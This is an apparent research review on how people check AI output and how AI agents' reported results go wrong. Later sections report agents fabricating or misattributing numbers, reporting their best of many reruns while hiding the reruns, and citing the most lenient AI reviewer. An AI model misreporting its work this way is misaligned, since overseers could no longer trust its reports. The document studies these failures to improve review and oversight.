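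On visual puzzles, the diagram led people to correct the AI's errors about 23 points less often and to reject correct reasoning about 19 points more often. This agrees with the prediction if the diagram made checking easier only for verbal puzzles. Each box in a verbal puzzle's diagram held one inference that a reader could check, whereas readers of a visual puzzle's diagram had to match abstract statements to details in a picture.

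Participants' impressions of the diagram did not match their performance. They found it more demanding than text for both kinds of puzzle, so it may have helped on verbal puzzles partly by getting people to check more, rather than by making the task feel easier. They were less satisfied with the diagram for verbal puzzles, where it helped, and more satisfied with it for visual puzzles, where it did harm. A reviewer's preference for one style of report is therefore weak evidence that the style leads to better decisions.

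The results of *PaperTrail* (2026) are harder to reconcile with the prediction. The system splits an AI's answers to questions about research papers into claims and shows the evidence for each, which should make checking easier. The 26 participants trusted the AI less when they used the system, but they did not rely on the AI significantly less. The researchers suggest that time limits may have kept several participants from editing the AI's text much. If so, checking became easier but still took more time than they had. The study may also have been too small to detect a modest change in reliance.

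Outside the maze experiments, researchers seldom deliberately varied how hard it was to check an AI's answer. The prediction that explanations help when they make checking easier cannot be refuted if researchers infer the ease of checking from whether the explanation helped. A fair test would first measure how long reviewers take to confirm a claim with and without a given metric, and then look at which errors they accept.

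The prediction may also be too strict, because a metric could help by showing people where to look. Bansal and colleagues' participants did better with the AI's recommendation and confidence score than either they or the AI did alone. A confidence of 62% suggests that an answer needs checking more than one with a confidence of 97%, even though it doesn't make the answer easier to check. The experiment had no group that saw recommendations without confidence scores, so it can't show how much the scores contributed. The AI's original scores also didn't match how often it was right, and the researchers had to correct them before using them.

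Palod and colleagues cite an experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which accurate confidence scores brought people's trust closer to the AI's reliability but did not improve their decisions, because people couldn't tell right answers from wrong ones among those with similar scores. An overall accuracy figure gives even less guidance. The 93.7% figure was the same for every bar exam candidate, so participants could not use it to decide which predictions to doubt.

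## How much reviewers check and what they catch

Most people say they check AI output. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a May 2025 survey of 1,503 people in the United States. Of the 890 who gave a usable answer to an open question about checking, 75% said they check at least sometimes, but only 13% said they always do. Another 24% said they rarely or never check.

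Someone who checks one answer in twenty could say they check "at least sometimes," and respondents meant different things by checking. A quarter said they compare the output with other sources, often through a search engine. About 11% said they check when a result looks suspicious or contradicts what they already know, which can catch an absurd claim but not a wrong number that looks plausible. Others said that checking defeats the purpose of using AI. One said, "I'm using AI to be quick and that's an extra step."

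### What people do

Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) is based on users' behavior in 9,830 conversations with the company's model Claude during one week in January 2026. In about one in eight, Claude produced an "artifact", such as code, a document or an interactive tool. Users gave more direction in these conversations. For example, they were 14.5 percentage points more likely to specify a format. But they were 3.7 points less likely to check facts, 5.2 points less likely to point out missing context and 3.1 points less likely to ask Claude to explain its reasoning.

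One possible explanation Anthropic offers is that finished-looking work discourages checking. But artifacts may also involve tasks in which facts matter less, such as designing a web page, and users may test the code or show the document to a colleague outside the conversation. The data cannot separate these possibilities. Checking was also rare in a small group observed directly, where the novices who made charts with ChatGPT tried to verify data only three times in 60 sessions.

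*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) distinguishes skepticism (recognizing that an AI's answer may be wrong), verification (checking it) and reliance. All 18 studies in its summary table examined reliance, but only six examined verification. So when a participant accepts a wrong answer, most of these studies don't show whether the person looked for an error and missed it or never looked.

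### How analysts check an AI's analysis

In *How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?*, Gu, Shang and colleagues (2023) watched 22 professionals at a large software company check analyses written by an early version of ChatGPT's data-analysis tool. The participants could read the AI's explanation and code, and sort and filter the data at each stage of the calculation. They had also just practiced on an analysis that contained an error, so they knew what might go wrong.

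The researchers recorded 52 checks. In 41 of them, the analyst first looked at what the AI had done, usually by following its explanation or code. Many analysts looked at the data only after something seemed wrong. Some of the most useful checks were simple. One analyst noticed that a list of Bollywood movies included *Jurassic World*, and another checked whether a column of percentages added up to 100.

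Reviewers who start from the AI's explanation can repeat its mistakes. One task asked how many items bought in November were returned. The question meant the number of different products, but the AI counted units. An analyst went through the original data by hand, using the AI's explanation and code to work out what the answer should be. The analyst therefore repeated the AI's misreading of the question, got a matching result, and declared the answer correct.

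Analysts noticed a possible problem in 34 of the 52 checks, although 39 of the analyses contained errors. At least five wrong analyses therefore raised no suspicion, even though the analysts' only task was to look for problems.

More recent observations suggest that many people who use agents look closely only when something seems wrong. Of the 15 participants in *MUSE* (2026), a study of a system for supervising data-science agents, three largely trusted the agent, eight skimmed its messages and results, and four read the intermediate results carefully. One of those who skimmed would "only check more carefully if something looked off". *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites interviews in which 17 developers similarly described using spot checks and rules of thumb instead of a full review.

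*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) shows that people supervising an agent can miss its mistakes. Twelve employees of a technology company, all familiar with agents, supervised one that browsed the web for them. When the task was to find out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium, ten of the 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. In another task, the participant believed the agent's log, which recorded three items in a shopping cart, even though the browser was also visible and showed two.

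Participants who accepted a wrong answer in these studies often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable. A process that seems reasonable is weak evidence that the answer is right, because an agent can follow a sensible plan and carry out one step badly. For example, comparing two models on the same 400 test items is a reasonable way to measure an improvement, but the result is wrong if the agent loaded last week's predictions for one of them.

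Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then built an interface that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The twelve people who tried it found errors faster, but their final answers were barely more accurate. When they missed an error, they were more confident than before that the agent was right. The study was too small to rule out a modest improvement in accuracy.

### Professionals paid to find flaws

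People might miss errors because they are busy or trust the AI too much. Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, tried to remove both causes. They recruited ten marketing, sales and business-development professionals who regularly used marketing data at work but had no professional experience in programming or data science. Each reviewed eight analyses of 27 weeks of data from a hypothetical TV company. A language model had written and run the code, then described its methods and results in plain language. Participants never saw the code, and the researchers corrected any description that did not match it.

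A highlighted note on every task warned that the AI often makes mistakes and that some may be hard to notice. Participants had to restate the AI's method in their own words and list its shortcomings. Participants received $8, and the three best performers earned another $6.

Even so, the group did not catch any flaw consistently. Many of the flaws that came up were noticed by only one person, and nobody noticed some of the ones that could have led to a bad decision. Lack of technical knowledge does not fully explain this, because most of these marketing and sales professionals missed that the AI had analyzed sudden peaks in sales without considering holidays.

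In another task, the AI chose a sales model because it had the lower mean squared error, the average of the squared gaps between predicted and actual sales. The error was about 134 million, which a manager could hardly interpret. Its square root, about 11,600, is in the same units as sales, so a manager could compare it with a normal week's sales. A chief marketing officer complained that "we're just supposed to trust the results", but a marketing associate thought the method looked productive and saw no obvious deficiencies.

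Participants were worst at noticing what the AI had left out. In one task, which was to add new variables that might help predict sales, nobody named a variable that the AI should have included but hadn't. Omissions are harder to notice than wrong statements because the reader has to know what a good analysis would have contained. Some of the most serious problems in an agent's report may be omissions, such as a failed run that it does not mention or a check for data leakage that nobody did.

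The professionals did find valid technical flaws. Virk and Liu report a total of 79 flaws found, of which 72.2% involved technical content, 33.3% involved marketing knowledge and 40.7% required neither. (A flaw could belong to more than one category.) The last two percentages are impossible for a total of 79. For example, 26 of 79 is 32.9% and 27 of 79 is 34.2%, so no count gives 33.3%. All three percentages fit a total of 54, so Virk and Liu may have confused two counts. The error does not affect the main result, but a reader would find it only by doing the division.

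Virk and Liu suspected that people overlooked the AI's decisions because the decisions were buried in paragraphs, or because no alternative came to mind. They tested both ideas on 18 more professionals, using new AI-written answers to the same eight tasks. For each person, half of the answers laid out the method in separate steps, and the other half also gave two alternatives for each step.

The steps clearly helped with only one of the flaws. The AI was supposed to find the best price between $800 and $1,200 but had tested only $1,000.

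| How the analysis appeared | Noticed that the AI had tested only one price |
|---|---|
| Paragraphs (first survey) | 5 of 10 |
| Separate steps | 8 of 9 |
| Separate steps with alternatives | 4 of 9 |

With groups this small, chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one between 8 of 9 and 5 of 10 about one time in seven. The alternatives were often technical, and may have distracted people from a simple mistake. But on four of the eight tasks, the people who saw alternatives found the most flaws, usually ones the alternatives did not mention. Perhaps the alternatives prompted them to think harder. Virk and Liu treat these results as early evidence.

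### A wrong p-value in an abstract

In *The effect of manuscript characteristics on quality assessment of scientific manuscripts*, Augusteijn, Wicherts and colleagues (2026) asked 687 academics who had published in psychology and 113 psychology students to rate the quality of a one-paragraph research abstract from 1 to 7 and name the three aspects that mattered most to them. The abstract described an ordinary study of test anxiety rather than an AI's work, and most of the data come from 2020.

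About half of the participants saw a p-value that did not fit the test statistic printed next to it. In one version, the abstract gave a t-statistic of 2.33 from a sample of 540 people, with "p < .001". A t-statistic is the effect divided by its standard error, and in a sample of that size it has to reach about 3.3 for p to fall below .001. The other participants saw "p = .01".

The wrong p-value had no detectable effect on the ratings (an estimated 0.002 points on the seven-point scale, 95% confidence interval −0.19 to 0.20). Only three of the 393 people who saw it identified the error. Participants paid more attention to sample size. About a quarter of them mentioned it or statistical power, and they rated the abstract about a quarter of a point higher when it described 540 people instead of 54. Sample size is easier to judge than a p-value, which has to be checked against the t-statistic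 with a table, a calculator or from memory.

More than three people may have noticed the mismatch. Nobody had asked participants to look for errors, and some may have seen it without ranking it among the three most important aspects. The p = 0.01 in the comparison abstract is also correct only for a one-sided test, while the more common two-sided test gives 0.02. This probably made little difference, given how few people reacted to the much larger error.

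The program Statcheck recalculates p-values and can detect ones that don't match the reported test statistics, so a reviewer's time is better spent on problems a program cannot find, such as an unsuitable comparison.

### How long to keep checking

A reviewer who stops early is not necessarily careless, because each extra minute of checking tends to find less than the one before. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models checking with search theory, the mathematics of looking for a hidden target, which Koopman set out in the 1940s. If a report contains an error, the probability of finding it within V minutes is:

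detection = 1 − exp(−V/κ)

Here κ (kappa) is the average time a reviewer takes to find a given error. If κ is 5 minutes, the reviewer finds 63% of errors in the first five minutes, another 23% in the next five, and only 9% in the five after that.

How long to check also depends on the stakes. Suppose a report has a probability q of containing a serious error. An error that the reviewer finds takes R minutes to repair, and one that the reviewer misses costs someone c minutes later. The expected cost of checking for V minutes is then:

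V + q × detection × R + q × (1 − detection) × c

Another minute of checking is worthwhile as long as it saves more than a minute of later work. The saving from an extra minute is q(c − R)exp(−V/κ)/κ, which shrinks as V grows. Setting it equal to 1 gives the best checking time:

V = κ ln(q/q†), where q† = κ/(c − R)

The threshold q† is the error rate below which checking takes more time than it saves. In Lijo's example, κ = 5, R = 10 and c = 600 minutes, so a missed error loses ten hours. The threshold is 5/590, or about 0.85%.

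Suppose 10% of an agent's reports contain an error. A reviewer who knows this should check each report for 5 × ln(0.10/0.0085) ≈ 12 minutes. A reviewer who believes the error rate is 1% will stop after less than a minute. The table shows the average outcome for each reviewer.

| Per report | Believes 10% (correct) | Believes 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Checking | 12.3 minutes | 0.8 minutes |
| Repairing errors found | 0.9 minutes | 0.2 minutes |
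| Later cost of missed errors | 5.1 minutes | 50.8 minutes |
| Total | 18.3 minutes | 51.8 minutes |
| Errors missed per 1,000 reports | 8.5 | 85 |

The overconfident reviewer appears to finish each report 12 minutes faster, but lets ten times as many errors through and uses 33.5 more minutes of the organization's time. Somebody else may spend that extra time months later, so the reviewer may never learn of it. A reviewer who overestimated the error rate by a factor of ten would waste much less time, only about 7 minutes per report.

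Under the model, apparent rigor could reduce checking even by reviewers who use their time sensibly. If decimals, charts and significance tests persuade them that an agent rarely makes mistakes, they will stop checking too soon. No experiment has yet traced this whole sequence in people, from the look of a report to a lower estimate of its error rate to less time spent checking.

In the model, as long as the true error rate is above the threshold, a well-informed reviewer responds to a more accurate agent by checking less, so the share of reports with a missed error stays at 0.85%. Making errors easier to find does reduce that share. If better-organized files cut the average time to find an error from five minutes to one, the reviewer would need only about 4 minutes per report and would miss fewer than 2 errors per 1,000 reports.

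Light checking can also be the right choice. If a missed error wasted one hour instead of ten, the threshold would rise to 10%, and the reviewer in the example should not check. Some of the people who told Kelley and colleagues that they don't check also said they use AI only for unimportant things, which is consistent with this.

The model assumes that a reviewer who searches long enough will find any error. That seems wrong, since there were flaws that none of the marketing professionals found. If a reviewer knows enough to recognize only 60% of the errors in an agent's reports, and 10% of reports contain one, then at least 4% of reports will get through with an error however long the reviewer spends. The exact formula depends on the shape of the detection curve, but Lijo proves that overconfidence never leads to more checking or fewer missed errors, whatever the shape.

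Lijo tested some of the predictions on AI reviewers, not people. A language model checked short financial briefs, 30% of which contained an error, and could look up each of nine figures in the original company filings. When the model had the correct error rate, no errors got through. When the instructions put the rate at 3%, it looked up about seven fewer figures, and errors got through in 22.5% of briefs. Each time it missed an error, it had not looked up a figure that would have exposed it. But the AI could work out what to do because the instructions also stated the costs of a lookup and an error, which people rarely know.

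The nearest human evidence Lijo discusses is an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues with management consultants. On a task chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly, consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes and were right 84.5% of the time. Those with GPT-4 and some training in using it took 26.2 minutes and were right 60.0% of the time. They were faster and more often wrong, as the model predicts for people who trust an AI too much. However, they might also have checked little because a wrong answer in an experiment had few consequences for them.

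### What a track record teaches

A reviewer's estimate of an agent's error rate presumably comes partly from experience with it. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested how well people learn from such experience. Psychology students answered questions about physics, probability, logic and facts, then discussed five of the questions with an AI, which argued for the answer the researchers had assigned. For some students, the AI was right in all of the first four conversations, and for others it was wrong in all four. The researchers then recorded whether the AI changed the student's mind in the fifth.

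In one of the experiments, with 420 students, the last question was the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average). The AI always argued for the wrong answer. Some students learned the correct answer after each conversation, and others did not.

| AI's record in the first four conversations | Switched to the wrong answer, with feedback | Switched to the wrong answer, without feedback |
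|---|---|---|
| Always right | 67% | 38% |
| Always wrong | 21% | 48% |

With feedback, students learned to distrust the AI that had always been wrong. Without feedback, they followed that AI 48% of the time and the one that had always been right 38% of the time, a difference that could easily be chance. In an earlier experiment without feedback, which used questions students were unsure of, the AI changed their minds about 90% of the time whether its record was perfect or terrible.

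Feedback could also mislead students. Two thirds of those who had seen the AI proved right four times gave up a correct answer that they had been almost certain of when the AI disagreed. Reviewers could make the same mistake with an agent that has produced several good reports and then produces a bad one.

People's trust in the AI was high from the first conversation and fell mainly when feedback exposed mistakes, although Jones and colleagues had expected people to start out wary and trust the AI more as it proved itself. In the experiment on uncertain questions, students without feedback rated the AI that was always wrong as making more errors than the one that was always right, but they followed both equally often. A reviewer who says that an agent "sometimes gets things wrong" may therefore accept its next report as readily as someone who has never noticed an error.

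The experiments differ from the review of an agent's work in important ways. The participants were students, the conversations were short, and the researchers had told the AI to be as persuasive as possible. The students were also not supposed to consult other sources, whereas a reviewer can open the files. But reviewers seldom get feedback as quick and clear as the students did. If nobody reruns the analyses, a reviewer can approve reports for a year and learn little about how many were correct.

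Even if reviewers properly audit fifty reports and find no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 5.8%, at the usual 95% confidence level. To show that the rate is below the 0.85% threshold in Lijo's example, they would have to audit 352 reports on the same kind of task and find no errors.

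## What goes wrong in the numbers agents report

An agent could arrive at its accuracy figure of 74.8% in several ways that should worry a reviewer.

| Problem | How the agent could have arrived at 74.8% |
|---|---|
| Fabricated number | No run produced the figure |
| Misattributed number | The old model scored 74.8% on a different set of questions |
| Selective reporting | The agent trained the new model twenty times and reported the best run |
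| Defensible but arbitrary choice | The agent marked "0.5" wrong where the answer key had "1/2", and accepting both would have removed most of the gain |

An agent's report can contain fabricated or misattributed numbers, which are false as stated. Its conclusion can also be wrong even if every number is true, because the agent reported results selectively or made an arbitrary choice in the analysis.

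### Papers that do not match the work

Much of the evidence on false numbers comes from *Into the Unknown* (2026), a benchmark in which agents write follow-ups to scientific papers. Scientists at US national laboratories supplied unpublished research directions from their own work and the conditions a follow-up must meet. Nine agents each wrote 15 papers, in fields such as plasma physics and computational chemistry. None of the 135 papers met every condition. Only 21 passed an integrity check, in which an AI judge compared each paper with the agent's code, logs and result files.

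Three agents wrote all 21 of those papers. Eleven of the 15 papers by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra passed, as did six by GPT-5.6 Sol and four by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues re-analyzed the judge's decisions one criterion at a time. Papers failed 52% of the checks on whether the code matched the written description and 38% of those on whether numbers could be traced to a source. They failed only 1% of the checks for results typed directly into the code, a more blatant form of cheating. In typical failures, a paper reported 400 training epochs (passes through the data) when the logs showed 320, or ten random seeds when the agent had run nine. The agent had done something close to what it described, so the description alone gave readers no way to spot the error.

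### Real numbers in the wrong place

To find out where unsupported numbers came from, Alfaqeeh and colleagues hand-labeled 256 numbers from 18 of the papers. They excluded 45 that were settings or extraction errors. Of the other 211, they traced 158 to the result the paper described. Another 47 appeared in the agent's files only for a different experiment, metric or run, and six did not appear at all. The 47 misattributed numbers made up 89% of the 53 unsupported ones. The sample deliberately included extra numbers that were easy to trace. After correcting for this, the researchers estimated the share at 81%.

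| What the paper reported | What the number was in the agent's files |
|---|---|
| A score of 0.9992 for the proposed method | The score of the baseline |
| An average error over three seeds | The error for one seed |
| An error of 0.045 for the proposed method | A standard deviation from a different experiment |
| An overhead multiplier of 1.57 | The time that one step took, 1.57 seconds |

The share of misattributed numbers may be overstated, because a number can match something in the files by coincidence. In a separate test, the researchers changed the last digits of reported numbers to make them wrong, and 88% of the altered numbers still matched an entry somewhere. An invented number would therefore often look like a misattributed one. Coincidence seems the most likely explanation for the 1.57 seconds, while swapping the baseline's score with the new method's looks more like a mix-up.

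Some of the six missing numbers came from earlier publications, and the agent may have calculated others while writing without saving them. The sample therefore can't establish a firm rate of fabrication.

In pilot runs for *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026), some agents wrote confident reports of entirely made-up results. Others reported published findings recalled from their training instead of analyzing the data. Recalled findings could be especially convincing, because they would match the literature if a reviewer checked.

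Alfaqeeh and colleagues also cite an earlier benchmark, MLR-Bench (2025), in which about 80% of the inspected cases had fabricated or invalidated results. That figure comes from older agents and includes both invented numbers and real numbers from faulty experiments.

A person reading only the report can catch some false numbers, such as a total that doesn't add up or an average that is impossible for the sample size. They might also notice a standard deviation in a column of averages because it looks too small. But a misattributed number often comes from a closely related run, so it has a plausible size and the usual number of decimal places, and a reader could study the table closely without finding the error.

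### Tracing a number to its source

The obvious check is to search the agent's files for the reported number. This barely works for misattributed numbers, because they are in the files. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues tried it, the search accepted between 87% and 95% of unsupported numbers, depending on the sample. They then built a program that also checks whether a matching number belongs to the result the paper describes. It uses fixed rules rather than an AI model, and works in five steps:

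1. It extracts each number with a decimal point, percent sign or exponent from the paper, together with the surrounding words. For a number in a table, it takes the row label, column header and caption.
2. It lists the numbers in the result files and logs, with their labels. It ignores the paper itself, the agent's notes and the code, because a number that an agent typed there is not evidence that an experiment produced it.
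3. It finds every entry that rounds to the reported number. An entry of 0.0804, for example, matches 8.04%.
4. It scores how well the words around the reported number match the label of each entry.
5. It repeats the scoring for ten decoys, which are slightly different numbers in the same sentence. For 74.8%, the decoys run from 73.8% to 75.8% in steps of 0.2 points, leaving out 74.8% itself.

The program certifies a number if its best score is at least 0.12 and higher than that of every decoy. The score is:

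score = shared words / √(distinct words in both × words around the number)

Suppose the paper gives 74.8% with the words "new", "model", "reached", "test" and "accuracy". An entry labeled "new model, test accuracy" shares four of these words, and the two sets contain five distinct words, so the score is 4/√(5 × 5) = 0.8. In one actual paper, the value 0.1000 matched 24 entries. The best match, a configuration setting, scored only 0.11, so the program did not certify the number.

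The program can still match a number to the wrong entry when labels are similar. An entry for "old model, validation accuracy" shares two words with the same sentence, and the two sets contain seven distinct words. Its score is 2/√(7 × 5), or about 0.34, well above the threshold. If the only 74.8% in the files were the old model's accuracy on other questions, the program could certify it as the new model's accuracy.

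This was uncommon in practice. Of the 85 numbers the program certified, the annotators had traced 78 to the right source (92%, with a 95% confidence interval of 84% to 97%). The figure was 27 of 29 on papers the researchers had set aside until the rules were final.

The program's main weakness is that it certifies only about 23% of the numbers in a typical paper. The annotators had traced 80 of the 126 numbers it did not certify, so a reviewer who took "not verified" to mean "false" would be wrong more often than right. The program missed some real matches because a sentence that reports several numbers contains many words unrelated to any one of them, which lowers the score. It missed others because, in a large grid of similar results, the decoys match as well as the real number does.

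Certification also doesn't show that the experiment was sound. The program could correctly trace 74.8% to a test run spoiled by data leakage.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues ran the program on 99 of the papers. It certified an average of 76% of the numbers in GPT-6 Astra's papers and 63% in GPT-5.6 Sol's, but only 8% to 17% for each of the other seven agents. The researchers argue that the gap reflects how traceable the numbers are, because the program's ability to find a traceable number did not seem to depend on the agent. But the program found only about a third of the traceable numbers in the labeled sample overall, and at that rate it could not have certified 76% of GPT-6 Astra's numbers. It must find a much larger share of the traceable numbers in GPT-6 Astra's papers, so clearer file labels may account for part of the gap.

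### An AI verifier and a second judge

The researchers also gave Claude Opus 5.5 the annotators' instructions and the same evidence, which was the passage from the paper and the three best-matching entries. The table compares the methods on 129 numbers that the researchers had not used for tuning.

| Method | Traceable numbers accepted (of 94) | Unsupported numbers accepted (of 35) |
|---|---|---|
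| Number appears anywhere in the files | 94 | 33 |
| Program | 51 | 6 |
| AI verifier | 91 | 11 |
| Program and AI verifier both accept | 51 | 1 |

The AI verifier found nearly all the traceable numbers but was more likely than the program to accept misattributed ones. Of the 53 unsupported numbers among the 211 labeled, the AI accepted 19 and the program accepted seven. Alfaqeeh and colleagues recommend letting the program certify what it can and using the AI to sort the rest for human review. The AI verifier relied on the program to find candidate entries, so the comparison doesn't show how well it would search the files by itself.

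The pass rate of 21 in 135 depends on the judge. The benchmark's official judge was GPT-6 Astra, the model behind the agent with the most passes. Claude Opus 5.5 regraded 30 of the papers under the same rubric and passed 12, while the official judge had passed six. The two judges agreed on 22 of the 30. Both ranked OpenAI's agents highest, Anthropic's second and the open-weight models (which anyone can download) last, so the official judge's ranking does not look like simple favoritism toward its own company. Claude was most lenient with Anthropic's agents, but the difference between companies was not statistically significant.

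Rerunning the official judge would not have revealed this disagreement. It graded each of the 135 papers four times, and its integrity verdict varied for only 11.

The official judge gave Claude Opus 5.5's papers high integrity scores, but the program certified only 14% of their numbers. Alfaqeeh and colleagues suggest that the judge checked only a handful of headline figures, which were mostly right, while many of the others were harder to trace. They treat this as a hypothesis because some of the uncertified numbers they read by hand were traceable after all. If they are right, a reviewer who confirms the headline accuracy still knows little about the other numbers in the table below it.

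### Reporting the best of several runs

A number can mislead even when it comes from exactly the run that the report describes, if the agent ran the experiment several times and chose the best result. Epoch AI, a research organization, caught agents doing this in a test called InnovationEval. Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 GPU hours to invent a better way of training a model (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). It compared their methods with SDPO, a technique from a recent paper that neither model had seen.

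Both agents struggled, and repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced better scores. Their transcripts show that they knew this would inflate the results. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of a model). Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and only for some metrics, while Sol's did not mention them. Owen and Bye leave open whether the agents were deliberately cheating, confused or behaving incoherently.

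Fable 5's method turned out to produce no improvement. On a generous assessment, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain. This fell to 15% after Epoch excluded improvements outside the task and compared the methods at similar training times. Part of the drop occurred because Sol's method is slow, so the drop does not measure the effect of selection alone.

Suppose an agent trains a model five times, changing only the random seed, and the scores have a standard deviation of 2 points. If the scores are normally distributed, the highest of the five is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean. Reporting only the best run therefore raises the reported score by an average of about 1.16 × 2 = 2.3 points, although the method is no better.

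The table extends this to other numbers of runs. The last column applies to the running example and assumes that the old and new models would both average 71.3% over many runs.

| Number of runs | Average inflation from reporting the best | Chance of a gain of 3.5 points or more |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points | 4% |
| 5 | 2.3 points | 18% |
| 20 | 3.7 points | 56% |
| 100 | 5.0 points | 98% |

An agent that made twenty attempts with a useless change would thus have a better than even chance of reporting a gain as large as the one from 71.3% to 74.8%. The "p = 0.03" beside the gain would not account for the repeated attempts, because an ordinary p-value assumes that the agent made one comparison and would have reported it whatever the result.

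A standard deviation of 2 points is realistic for at least some tests. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 attempts by coding agents at a standard set of programming tasks. The score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which single run they picked, and the standard deviation was above 1.5 points. They warn that reported improvements of 2 or 3 points may be noise. Their figures come from repeating a test with finished models, and retraining a model could produce more or less variation.

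### Mistaking noise for progress

Agents can also be misled by their own interim results. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) describes an agent that was trying to improve a model's ability to follow instructions. The model scored 47.3% before training and 52% after some training, on a quick test of 50 prompts. This looked like progress, but a test of 50 prompts has a standard error of 7 points, so a 4.7-point gain was weak evidence of improvement. When the agent switched to the full test of 541 prompts, it found that its training had made the model worse.

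That agent recovered, but many do not check. *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026) examined the logs of agents trying to speed up the training of a small language model. Only 16% of the results that the agents judged to be improvements beat the best result so far, yet the agents based later experiments on 91% of these supposed improvements. In a second task, designing computer hardware, 29% of the supposed improvements were real, but so were 20% of the results that the agents had judged to be no improvement, so the agents' judgments were a poor guide to what had worked.

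Gains can also shrink on new data. In *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), coding agents tuned their work on one year's data, and the gains were two thirds smaller on a later year's data. The same study estimated that detecting the benefit of upgrading the underlying model would take about 21 runs of each version.

A report may contain a few clues to selection and noise, such as the phrase "best checkpoint", a test with only 50 items, or a single score with no mention of how many runs the agent made. None of these proves that the agent discarded anything, and a report that leaves out the reruns, as Sol's did, looks the same as a report of one planned run. Even access to the files may not be enough to detect selective reporting. In *Into the Unknown*, the AI judge recorded it in only 5% of the checks that looked for it. Agents may have rarely done it in those papers, or the judge may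 have missed it.

Agents can select favorable reviews as well as favorable runs. R&D World, a trade publication, describes research agents that used several AI review tools on their own drafts. The agents gave the most weight to the most lenient tool, which recommended accepting early drafts. They cited it in their final reports, but human experts rejected the work.

### Reasonable analyses that disagree

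Sometimes an agent runs a sound analysis and reports it honestly, but another sound analysis would have given a different answer. Researchers knew of this problem long before AI agents. In one study, 29 teams analyzed the same data to determine whether soccer referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty teams found significant evidence that they do, and nine did not. The teams had made different choices, such as which other player characteristics to adjust for.

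Bertran and colleagues repeated the exercise with AI agents, using the soccer data, an experiment on programmers and a long-running survey of American voters. Each agent was told to estimate the same quantity, but chose how to clean the data, which variables to adjust for and which statistical model to use. A separate AI audited all 4,946 runs for serious errors and passed 67% of them. Even among the runs that passed, the estimates varied widely, and on the voter survey the agents disagreed about whether the effect was positive or negative.

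The researchers also varied the instructions. They told some agents that the hypothesis was implausible and encouraged others to search for an analysis that would support it. The share of agents that found support differed between the two groups by 34 to 66 percentage points, depending on the dataset. Merely calling the hypothesis plausible or implausible made a modest difference. The AI auditor rejected 57% of runs with the strongest encouragement, compared with 23% of runs with neutral instructions. The audit reduced the effect of the encouragement but did not eliminate it.

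Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, found that assigning an agent a belief could be enough to affect the result it reported. They gave agents opposing views on four questions, such as whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state. They told all the agents to analyze the data rigorously, without telling any of them to reach a particular result. Each agent tried 100 statistical models over ten rounds and chose one to report.

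Agents with a pro-immigration persona tended to report that immigration raised support for welfare, while those with an anti-immigration persona tended to report that it lowered support. The gap between their average estimates was 72% as large as the gap between human researchers with opposing views who analyzed the same data. A smaller gap remained when the data were shuffled to remove any real relationship between immigration and attitudes to welfare.

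The researchers used logs of every step to trace how the gap arose. In the first round, agents with opposing views got nearly identical results. Two of them later found a similar small negative effect in a simple analysis. The anti-immigration agent took it as evidence, while the pro-immigration agent suspected that differences between countries were distorting it and tried a more complex model. The gap grew as such decisions accumulated, and again when each agent picked its final model.

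Bertran et al. and Miao et al. therefore disagree about how much a mild framing matters. One likely reason is that Miao et al. required every agent to fit 100 statistical models and choose among them, which gave a belief more chances to influence the result. The two teams also used different AI models, and one counted yes-or-no conclusions while the other compared the sizes of estimated effects.

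### What expert reviewers could see

Miao and colleagues also tested whether reviewers could find anything wrong with these analyses. An AI reviewer passed 137 of the 160 final reports (86%), and the gaps described above come only from those 137. Reviewers with PhD-level training in statistics or related fields then judged 40 of the analyses, three reviewers for each, without knowing that an AI had done the work. A majority passed 31 of the 40 (78%).

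The reviewers often disagreed. Their agreement was 0.30 on AC1, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This weakens the conclusion that the analyses were sound, because three other experts might have passed a different set of reports. A single reviewer's approval is also fairly weak evidence that an analysis is sound.

Reviewers worked from a structured summary about as detailed as a typical publication. They could see that an agent had adjusted for differences between countries and judge whether that was reasonable, but they couldn't see the 99 models that the agent had fitted and not reported. A reader of any report can likewise see the agent's choices in the method section, but has to work out what the alternatives were and can't tell what results they would have produced.

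Miao and colleagues propose measuring how unusual a reported result is with an "m-value", the probability that another plausible analysis of the same data would give a result at least as extreme. They estimate it by having AI agents run and record many such analyses. By this measure, 13.5% of the human teams' results on immigration were among the most extreme 5% of possible results. An unusual result can still come from the best analysis, so a low m-value is a reason to ask why the analyst chose that method. Each agent took about 15 minutes and cost about $1.68, so running more analyses is affordable.

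### Accurate numbers with the wrong emphasis

A report can also mislead through what it emphasizes. According to Owen and Bye, both InnovationEval write-ups described their methods in detail, although the methods did little, and barely acknowledged the existing work they built on. The statements were not directly untrue, but a reader would have misjudged what the agents had achieved.

Poor judgment can have a similar effect even without overselling. Epoch AI tests models on tasks from its own staff's work, such as planning research projects, and holds the models to the standards it expects of people (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of six recent models met the standard for employees on any task. In research tasks, the models struggled to pick out the key findings.

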